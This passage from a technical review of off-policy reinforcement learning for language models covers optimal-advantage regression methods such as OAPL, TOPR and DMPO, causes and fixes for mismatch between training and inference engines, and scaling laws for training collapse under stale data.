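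$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is the best policy because the objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^\star(x),\qquad V^\star(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$$

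The constant $V^\star$ is the same for every answer to a prompt.

For example, suppose the reference policy picks answers A and B equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, and $\beta=1$. Then $V^\star=\log\frac{e+1}{2}=0.620$, and the best policy picks A 73.1% of the time. For A, the left side of the equation is $\log(0.731/0.5)=0.380$ and the right side is $1-0.620=0.380$. For B, both sides are −0.620.

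A trainer can fit the equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides:

$$\sum_i\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y_i)-V^\star(x)\big)\right)^2$$

At the best policy every term is zero, so the total is zero whether the data is 80% A or 20% A. The formula uses the reference policy's probabilities and doesn't need those of the answer's source. A trainer can therefore use human-written solutions, for which nobody can compute an importance ratio. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, is based on the same equation.

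The KL penalty is essential because without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and no such equation holds for the others. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved that, within a broad class of off-policy updates, an update leaves the best policy unchanged once training reaches it only if it either uses importance weights for whole outputs or combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to $V^\star$. The second option keeps the best policy as an end point of training, though it doesn't recover the on-policy gradient.

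The proof also assumes that the same action always has the same result. This is true when a model writes text, because each token is only added to the end of the text. If a tool's results vary at random, the equation holds only on average, and the method can settle on the wrong policy.

### OAPL

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, first used this regression on fresh data. Before training, their method, A\*-PO, estimates $V^\star$ from eight answers per prompt generated by the starting model. It then needs only one new answer per prompt at each step. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with A\*-PO took 11.0 hours and scored 76.2% on MATH500, while the same model trained with GRPO took 20.2 hours and scored 73.2%.

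Ritter and colleagues adapted A\*-PO to stale data. Their algorithm, OAPL (optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy), uses the version of the model that wrote the data as the reference policy. The generators write a group of $G$ answers to each prompt, and the trainer estimates the constant from their rewards:

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\left(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}\right)$$

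After a fixed number of updates, the system copies the new weights to the generators, discards all stored answers and starts again. OAPL uses the probabilities that the generation program recorded as its reference, so it doesn't need old logits, and one penalty covers both lag and engine mismatch. Each round has a new reference, so the penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point forever. In the A/B example, a second round would raise A from 73.1% to 88.1%.

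Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, copying the weights to the inference engine every 50 updates. They compared it with a version of GRPO that used data at most one update old and corrected for engine mismatch with importance weights. OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of competition problems, both with one attempt per problem and with five or ten. Its outputs also stayed varied, while GRPO's became much more uniform. OAPL training remained stable when the weights were copied only every 100 updates. Lag falls to zero after each copy, so the average lag was about half the interval between copies. OAPL's advantage can't have come from fresher data, but the comparison doesn't show how GRPO would have done at the same lag.

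Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL on programming, with lag reaching about 400 updates. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on answers it had written before training began, then had the trained model write a second, smaller set. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on the LiveCodeBench test. DeepCoder is a public model that other developers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 training answers and DeepCoder about 650,000, although some of DeepCoder's were shorter. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and compared OAPL with the lower score they measured. They also reported the best of four OAPL checkpoints, which slightly favours their method.

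*KARL* (2026) used OAPL to train agents that search for information, starting from large mixture-of-experts models such as GLM 4.5 Air. Training was stable without adding importance weights, deleting stale data or using router replay, which makes the training program use the same experts as the generation program.

### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

The regression stops changing an output's probability once that probability has moved as far as the equation requires, because the error is then zero. A plain policy gradient has no such stopping point. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that on old data this is dangerous for bad outputs but not for good ones.

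With a reward of +1 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, an unweighted policy gradient raises the log-probability of good outputs and lowers that of bad ones. Training on the good outputs is imitation, and it eventually levels off because a log-probability can't rise above zero. The log-probability of a bad output, however, can fall without limit. In on-policy training, the fall stops because the model no longer produces outputs that have become very unlikely. With a fixed set of old data, the model keeps training on the same bad outputs, and each pass lowers their probability further until the model's weights are badly distorted.

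Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) gives every good output a weight of 1 and every bad output a weight equal to its importance ratio, capped at 1. The table compares these weights with those of other methods, treating each output as a single action.

| Output | Importance ratio | No weights | Full importance weights | PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Good | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
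| Bad | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

As the first row shows, TOPR doesn't use the ratio for good outputs because an importance weight would make relearning a correct answer very slow once the model has almost stopped producing it. In the third row, the push against a bad output fades as the output becomes rarer. Le Roux and colleagues proved that this keeps the objective bounded, and that any fixed minimum weight on bad outputs, however small, would leave it unbounded.

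In a test of Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), Llama 3 8B trained on grade-school mathematics using 16 solutions per problem that it had written beforehand. Without importance weights, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs had no readable final answer. PPO soon stopped improving because most outputs had left its clip range. DPO did better than PPO, and TOPR did best. Training on good outputs alone was stable but substantially less accurate. TOPR worked best when good outputs made up only about 10–20% of the effective training data.

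Full importance weights performed as well as TOPR in the standard set-up, which capped the size of each gradient. Le Roux and colleagues then loosened the cap and used data in which 60% of the outputs were bad. With these changes, full importance weights damaged the model, raising its share of unreadable answers from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved it.

These answers were at most 512 tokens long, and longer ones may weaken the method. In the earlier 1,000-token example, the median importance ratio was about 0.007. With ratios that small, TOPR would give most bad outputs almost no weight, and the model would learn mainly by imitating good ones.

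### DMPO for diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a masked answer and fills in the tokens in any order, so an answer's exact probability is an average over all possible orders. Even estimating this probability takes a lot of computing, and recalculating importance ratios after every update means repeating the estimate. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called DMPO.

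DMPO trains the model to imitate $\pi^\star$, with the pretrained model as the reference policy. It can't sample from $\pi^\star$, so it weights each rollout by

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\mu(y)}\propto\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the rollout. In the A/B example, if the reference policy wrote the data, A gets a weight of 1.46 and B gets 0.54, and imitating the weighted answers leads to 73.1% A. The current policy does not appear in the formula, so the weights stay the same however many updates the trainer makes. Zhu and colleagues made up to 24 updates on each batch of rollouts and training stayed largely stable. The weights can still be noisy if $\pi^\star$ is far from $\mu$, but reusing a batch doesn't make them noisier.

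With few rollouts per prompt, this version failed. Every weight is positive, so the model also learned to imitate bad answers, which made answers it hadn't sampled less likely. On Sudoku, the model did not improve until Zhu and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the weights. Their simplest baseline is 1, which changes the weights in the example to +0.46 and −0.46. But repeated updates with these weights would push the probability of A towards 100% instead of 73.1%. Another of their baselines avoids this shift by using the current policy's probabilities, so the weights change as the policy changes.

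The table gives accuracy for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on answers of 256 tokens. The third column gives the best result among four other reinforcement learning methods.

| Task | Before training | Best other method | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.8% | 81.7% | 82.4% |
| MATH500 | 35.0% | 38.0% | 38.2% |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 14.5% | 67.2% | 80.9% |
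| Sudoku | 6.1% | 24.2% | 63.8% |

DMPO's lead was large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Its Sudoku result also depended on the starting model, and it reached only about 25% when it started from two versions of LLaDA that already had extra training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two diffusion models on four elementary tasks. Their results provide little evidence about ordinary language models, which can compute an answer's probability in one pass.

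### Coverage and the constant

The main objection to the regression is that it enforces the equation only on outputs in the data. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which also earns 1, and the reference policy picks each answer a third of the time. If the data contains only A and B, the estimated constant is still 0.620, although the true one is now 0.763. The fitted policy gives A 48.7% and B 17.9%, which leaves C at its reference probability of 33.3%, whereas the best policy would give it 42.2%. If many answers were missing, the data would determine their total probability but not how the model divides it among them.

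Brantley and colleagues reply that the starting model only needs some chance of solving each prompt. At a 5% success rate, 50 attempts include a correct answer more than 90% of the time. They argue that developers don't expect reinforcement learning to solve problems that the model never solves in that many attempts. In their tests, using more answers to estimate the constant improved accuracy, up to about eight answers. Dropping prompts that the model had failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. But they fitted the equation to fresh answers in these runs, so the results test the estimate of the constant and not the coverage of old data.

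The estimate of the constant is also biased in small groups because of the logarithm. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that the fitted targets then add up to less than 100%. In the A/B example with groups of two, the average targets are 60.5% for A and 36.7% for B. The model's probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the missing 2.9% is shared between the answers, with most going to A. With $\beta=0.01$, 29% is missing. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that the method rewards high-scoring answers too aggressively, most of all when $\beta$ is small.

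Ritter and colleagues avoided this by using two penalty strengths, 1 for estimating the constant and 0.001 for the regression. This works well, but the derivation no longer holds. In the A/B example, A's probability would have to rise by a factor of $e^{380}$, but it can only double. No policy satisfies the equation, so the fit is a compromise that depends on the data. Sakhi and colleagues explain that the larger penalty brings the constant closer to the group's average reward, which makes the target less aggressive. OAPL's results are therefore good evidence for the algorithm as Ritter and colleagues ran it, but not for the exact equation.

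Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing the regression target with the reward minus the group's average, plus $\beta$. In the A/B example with a large group, this gives 62% A instead of 73%. They compared the new target with OAPL on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At a lag of 32, OAPL collapsed when $\beta$ was small, and it was also unstable at lags up to 256. The new target stayed stable and led to higher rewards. OAPL used only one strength in these tests, so its failures don't contradict the results of Ritter and colleagues.

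A trainer can also avoid estimating the constant separately. The equation implies that $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the trainer can minimise its variance within each group. Cao and colleagues show that this amounts to a policy gradient with a KL penalty and a group-average baseline, much like GRPO without importance ratios. A related method learns the constant together with the policy, so errors in one pass directly into the other. *DISA* (2026) instead estimates the constant before training and then freezes it.

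None of these changes supplies outputs missing from the data. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the group-average method requires data that covers every policy the trainer might consider, because the method can overrate outputs that the data hardly contains. They prove that slightly lowering the baseline weakens this requirement, so that the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy the data covers well. Lowering the baseline and adding the extra $\beta$ in Sakhi and colleagues' target both have the same effect as adding some imitation of the old data. This keeps the model closer to the policy that generated the data, so further progress depends on collecting new outputs.

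## Keeping rollouts fresh and the two engines identical

Developers can also prevent training data from going off-policy by making the generation and training programs compute the same probabilities, which removes engine mismatch, and by sending new weights to the generators more often, which reduces lag. Weighting and clipping only limit the harm from off-policy data after it has been generated, and they can discard useful answers. The main drawback of prevention is that making the two programs agree exactly can more than double the running time.

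Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, add that correcting with importance weights leaves a "deployment gap", because the weights tune the model for the training program's probabilities but users get their answers from the generation program. Only removing the mismatch makes the trained and deployed models the same.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

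Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model computes many long sums for every token, and different programs add the numbers in different orders. The generation program writes one token at a time, while the training program processes all the tokens of an answer at once, so each has its own *kernels*, the small GPU programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication.

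A single program can give different answers to the same request, usually because the batch size changes. A GPU divides up its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling, and that number varies with demand. Many people blame the unpredictable timing of parallel hardware instead, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU returns identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. In one test, a Qwen3 model that always picked its most likely token answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

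Mixture-of-experts models magnify these differences. In each layer, a router scores the experts and activates the few that score highest. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding error can swap them, and a different expert then processes the token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran about 20 million tokens from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through both programs. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the smaller model.

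### Training with no engine mismatch

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, first released in May 2026, measured how much harm engine mismatch does by itself. It introduced VeXact, a generation program whose token probabilities match the training program's to the last bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order. The researchers trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used generation program, and changed nothing else.

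The largest test trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method. The trainer made one update per batch, so neither lag nor reuse of old data could explain a difference. With vLLM, rewards rose until about step 280 and then fell.

| Run | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
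| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Next, the researchers tested GRPO with several updates per batch on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They tried recomputing the old policy's token probabilities in the training program and using the ones that the generation program recorded, but both approaches failed. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed at about 0.93. VeXact also did better in further runs with other random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model.

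Recomputation fails because it treats the training program as the source of the data. In the earlier example, a token had a probability of 0.200 in the generation program and 0.210 in the training program. The correct weight is 1.05, but the recomputed ratio starts at exactly 1. This error is negligible for one token, but the researchers found that across a batch it skewed the updates in a consistent direction that depended on the sign of the advantage, with a larger effect on tokens from bad answers.

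Recorded probabilities give the right ratio, but the training program still computes the gradient, so an update can raise a token's probability in that program without raising it in the generation program. In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage. None did with VeXact, which is surprising because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token can easily move another the wrong way.

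The average KL divergence between the current policy and the old one, which developers often monitor as a warning sign, also failed under recomputation. It stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in this calculation came from the training program, so it did not measure the gap between the two programs. Measuring that gap directly works better, since it grew before every collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

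One combination of existing corrections came close to the VeXact run. It multiplies each token's GRPO loss, $L_t$, by a truncated weight, and it also rejects whole answers:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[D(y)\le\tau\big]\,\sum_t \min(k_t,\,2)\,L_t,\qquad k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Here $k_t$ is the engine-mismatch factor from the earlier split of the importance ratio. $D(y)$ measures the mismatch over the whole answer, and the method drops the answer if $D(y)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Truncation handles single tokens with extreme ratios, while rejection handles answers in which many small differences add up. Rejection worked better when $D$ was based on $k_t$ than when it was based on the ratio between the current policy and the recorded probabilities. That ratio also reflects how much the model has learned. The researchers tested these combinations only on the 1.7-billion-parameter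 model. They note that without an exact run for comparison, developers must choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

### Making the two programs agree

*Batch-invariant kernels* add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is the hardest to convert, because GPUs speed it up by splitting long texts into pieces. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and into a different number under another. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size, for example at 256 tokens, so the same text always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another generation program, adopted the same approach.

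Reproducible generation removes engine mismatch only if the training program does the same arithmetic. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers matched every vLLM kernel with its counterpart in the training program TorchTitan. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then earned a higher reward within 100 steps than it did with mismatched kernels. For large models, developers split each multiplication across several GPUs, and the number of GPUs also changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this with kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed tree-shaped order.

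Qi and colleagues propose a much simpler change, switching the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16, which most developers train in, covers a much wider range of magnitudes, while FP16 is more precise. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16. Rounding errors are therefore about eight times smaller in FP16, and the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller. FP16 can't represent very large or very small numbers, but standard training software avoids most of the trouble by scaling gradients up before the calculation and back down afterwards.

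To test this, Qi and colleagues picked 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only BF16 correction that stayed stable reached 95% by weighting whole answers and masking those with extreme weights. In FP16, training reached 99%, and a plain policy gradient with importance weights did as well as more complex methods. On AIME 2024, FP16 scored 39% and the stable BF16 correction scored 34%. Qi and colleagues attribute this difference to the deployment gap, although the correction's noisy weights also slowed learning.

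For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues developed *routing replay*. The generation program records which experts it used for each token, and the training program then uses the same ones. The training program still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can keep learning. Replay halved the KL divergence between the two programs, to about the level of a model without experts, and cut the number of tokens on which they differed widely by a factor of ten. Training also became more stable. But replay does not improve every run. *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reports a 38% smaller mismatch but no change in the reward curves.

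These remedies vary widely in cost:

| Remedy | Measured effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant generation (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| Identical kernels in both programs (vLLM) | Training 2.4 times slower |
| FP16 in both programs (Qi and colleagues) | No slowdown |
| 32-bit generation with BF16 training (Qi and colleagues) | Generation nearly 3 times slower |
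| Routing replay (Ma and colleagues) | 3.45% slower |
| Routing replay (*Relax*) | Steps 32% slower in the verl library, 1.9% slower in Relax |

The two slowdowns for exact arithmetic come from early versions that their developers had not fully optimised. The second also comes from a small synchronous demonstration on one machine, so it is weak evidence of the slowdown in a large asynchronous system.

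### Weight updates during generation

Lag remains even when the two engines run identical programs. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by updating the generators while they are writing answers, as AReaL does. The generators load new weights after every training step, so the first tokens of a long answer are the stalest and the last ones are nearly fresh. The maximum lag, in updates, is the time needed to write an answer divided by the time for one training step, rounded up. If a long answer takes ten minutes and a training step takes two, no token is more than five updates old.

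Piché and colleagues compared PipelineRL with the conventional approach, which generates enough answers for several updates and then stops to train on them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with 128 GPUs. PipelineRL reached the same reward in about half the time of a conventional run with 32 updates per round, the most that remained stable; with 64, conventional training diverged. PipelineRL's oldest tokens had a higher lag than any in the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was about the same as with eight updates per round, because most of its tokens were much fresher. The speed comparison is partly an estimate, because Piché and colleagues simulated the conventional system with their own software and fewer GPUs.

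*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that this kind of training also raised the level at which performance plateaued, which few other design choices did. Limiting the lag to four updates worked as well as limiting it to eight.

Updating the weights in the middle of an answer also introduces a small mismatch. Generators store intermediate results for the text so far to save time, and after an update these results still come from the old weights. Recomputing them removes the mismatch but slows generation.

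A system that updates its generators less often can use a measurement to decide when to update them. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles while the generator kept its initial weights. For ten steps, importance sampling kept the model about as close to an on-policy run as two on-policy runs are to each other. At step 11, the effective sample size fell below half the batch size and the model began to move away from the on-policy run. By step 30, its KL divergence from on-policy training was 152 times the normal difference between runs. Li and colleagues therefore send new weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch size, which kept the model from moving away in their 40-step runs.

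### Repairing the gap with truncated weights

Many developers accept the mismatch and correct for it. The most common method is truncated importance sampling, which Feng Yao and colleagues proposed for engine mismatch in 2025. It multiplies each token's update by $\min(k_t, C)$, where $C$ is often 2. The cap leaves some bias, but the method needs no new kernels and works with any generation program that records its probabilities. With GRPO, it requires an extra pass through the model to get $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Qi and colleagues estimate that this pass takes about a quarter of the training computation.

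There is good evidence that this can be enough. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three ways. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly both with importance weights and with exactly matching engines. But in Qi and colleagues' tests, token-level truncation only delayed the collapse, which came after accuracy had peaked at 82% in one framework and 88% in the other. They made four updates per batch, so their data was also slightly stale, which may have made collapse harder to prevent with a correction that covers only engine mismatch.

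A fixed cap also treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that the ratio can be written as

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the training program's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs in log-odds. If the training program's odds are twice as high, $k_t$ is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 10% but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 99%. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depended on confidence. A cap on $k_t$ therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens and lets equally abnormal disagreements on confident tokens through. The proposed alternative caps $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ instead, which gives a limit on $k_t$ that tightens as confidence rises. It had the highest average accuracy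 of the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

### Mismatch and the learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that mismatch is just a fixed numerical error. When they trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, the mismatch grew along with the noise in the gradient, and it surged at about the time accuracy collapsed. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value kept the mismatch small with the same software and number format. The researchers suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have a greater effect.

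They start with the normal learning rate and halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They set the interval based on when the average answer length jumped early in training. It tripled within a few steps, at about step 110 for the smaller model and step 90 for the larger one. The best intervals were 204 and 160 steps, about 1.8 times those step counts. Training stayed stable for both models at these intervals, but the smaller model still collapsed with an interval of 250 steps. The factor of 1.8 comes from only these two models, so it may not apply to others.

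*Beyond Precision* also contradicts Qi and colleagues' results for FP16. They had found it more stable than BF16 on several models, including a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but in the *Beyond Precision* experiment it collapsed in much the same way as BF16. No experiment has yet explained the difference. Zhang and colleagues got a better result from truncation than Qi and colleagues did. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, token-level truncation was the only importance-sampling correction that prevented collapse, and adding the learning-rate schedule improved accuracy further.

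This account is compatible with the VeXact results. If large updates increase the mismatch and the mismatch makes later updates worse, then either smaller updates or exact arithmetic can break the cycle. Li and colleagues found a nearly constant numerical mismatch of about 0.02 nats per token with a low-precision generator, but their runs lasted 40 steps, and the mismatch in *Beyond Precision* surged only around step 300.

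### Score centering

Imitation learning works well on text from a completely different model, so it seems odd that tiny rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a part of the update that they call *drift*. Let $q$ be the generation program's distribution over the next token, $R$ the reward and $s$ the *score*, which is the gradient of the token's log-probability in the training program. The average update then splits into two parts:

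$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The first part is zero when the two programs agree, because a distribution's average score under itself is zero. Only the second part depends on which tokens led to higher rewards.

Suppose the training program gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, the generation program gives A 52%, and both answers earn a reward of 1. The average update should be zero, since neither answer is better. But if the model's only weight is the log-odds of A, the score is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average update is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02, which makes A more likely. The generation program then receives the new weights and again gives A too high a probability, so the next update raises A's probability further. In imitation learning, the model settles once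 it matches a fixed source of text, but here the source changes with the model, so the error keeps growing.

GRPO's group averages don't remove the drift, because advantages average to zero over all the answers to a prompt but not at each point within an answer. The expected advantage is positive after a good start and negative after a mistake.

Score centering subtracts the average score, which is 0.02 in the example, from every token's score. This cancels the drift without any importance ratios. Computing the average exactly would require the generation program's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, so Marek and Ryabinin store only those of the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the training program. Score centering lengthened their runs by less than 1%.

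Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering by storing a 30-billion-parameter model's numbers at lower and lower precision during generation. With a mild 8-bit format, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy. When the generator's stored intermediate results used 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. The researchers made the mismatch severe and the answers short to stand in for long runs with a milder mismatch. They argue that drift accumulates, which could explain why some developers find low-precision generation harmless while others see runs diverge even at higher precision.

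A fix for lag can fail against numerical mismatch. In experiments by Li and colleagues, PPO remained stable when the generator received new weights only every 64 steps, but collapsed when the generator used low precision. They attribute the stability under lag to centring PPO's clip range on the version of the model that generated the data. When they centred it on the latest version before each batch instead, PPO failed under lag too, as Hilton and colleagues had found on video games. The table gives the accuracy of Li and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model on 64 test puzzles after 40 steps. The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

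| Correction | Low-precision generator | Generator with its initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, centred on the latest version | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Advocates of prevention and of correction largely agree that these failures come from a small but consistent bias that enters each update and returns to the generator with the new weights. They also agree that PPO's clip does not remove numerical mismatch, and that a suitable correction can match exact arithmetic when the mismatch is mild. The table suggests that prevention matters more for lag than for numerical mismatch. Score centering fully made up for low precision, but with stale weights the best correction still finished 14.5 points below on-policy training, even though that model's KL divergence from an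 on-policy run was only about twice the divergence between two on-policy runs.

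## How much lag training tolerates before it collapses

Published limits on lag range from one update to several hundred. According to Hugging Face, open-instruct, a training library from the research institute AI2, allows a lag of one step by default and eight in production. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that models trained on answers 256 updates old did about as well as models trained on fresh ones. The limits differ partly because they count updates, while the harm depends on how much the model has changed and how the training algorithm treats old data. Even two experiments with the same model and learning rate contradict each other.

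Lag tolerance matters most for agents. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a software task takes an agent over 100 minutes, and the tests that score it take another 5 to 20. If each update takes one minute, the result can be 120 updates old when it reaches the trainer. To keep the lag within eight updates, the trainer would have to slow to one update every 15 minutes.

### The collapse scaling laws

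Song and colleagues tested ordinary GRPO, whose only protection against stale data is its clip. Their generators received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to 0. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using a new batch of 2,048 answers for each update. They combined three values of $S$ with four constant learning rates, written $\eta$, and counted a run as collapsed when its average training reward dropped abruptly and severely. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

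| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the interval between weight transfers (in updates) multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate. Every run where this product was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less was stable, and every run where it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. In further runs with $S=32$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable at a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the boundary would fall at an interval of only two or three updates.

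The time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. In every unstable run, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate came to $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Sending new weights four times as often did not delay the collapse unless it brought the run below the stability boundary.

These times are approximate, because a collapse shows up only when the generators start using the damaged weights. With $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the first new weights were already damaged, so the model could have failed at any point in the first 32 updates. The slower runs narrow the total to between $2.88\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$, if it is the same for all of them.

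Song and colleagues attribute the boundary to the distance between the generators' weights and the trainer's. AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales gradients so that the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. The distance therefore grows with the learning rate times the number of updates since the last transfer. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error that stale data adds to an update is at most proportional to this distance.

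The paper uses a mathematical model of feedback to explain the collapse time. It assumes that the error pushes the AI model further in the direction it has just moved. If the push is weak compared with the random noise in the gradients, it dies out, but if it is strong enough, the AI model keeps drifting in one direction, at a speed set by the learning rate, until GRPO's objective is no longer a reliable guide. The distance to that point is fixed, so reaching it takes a fixed total learning rate, summed over training steps.

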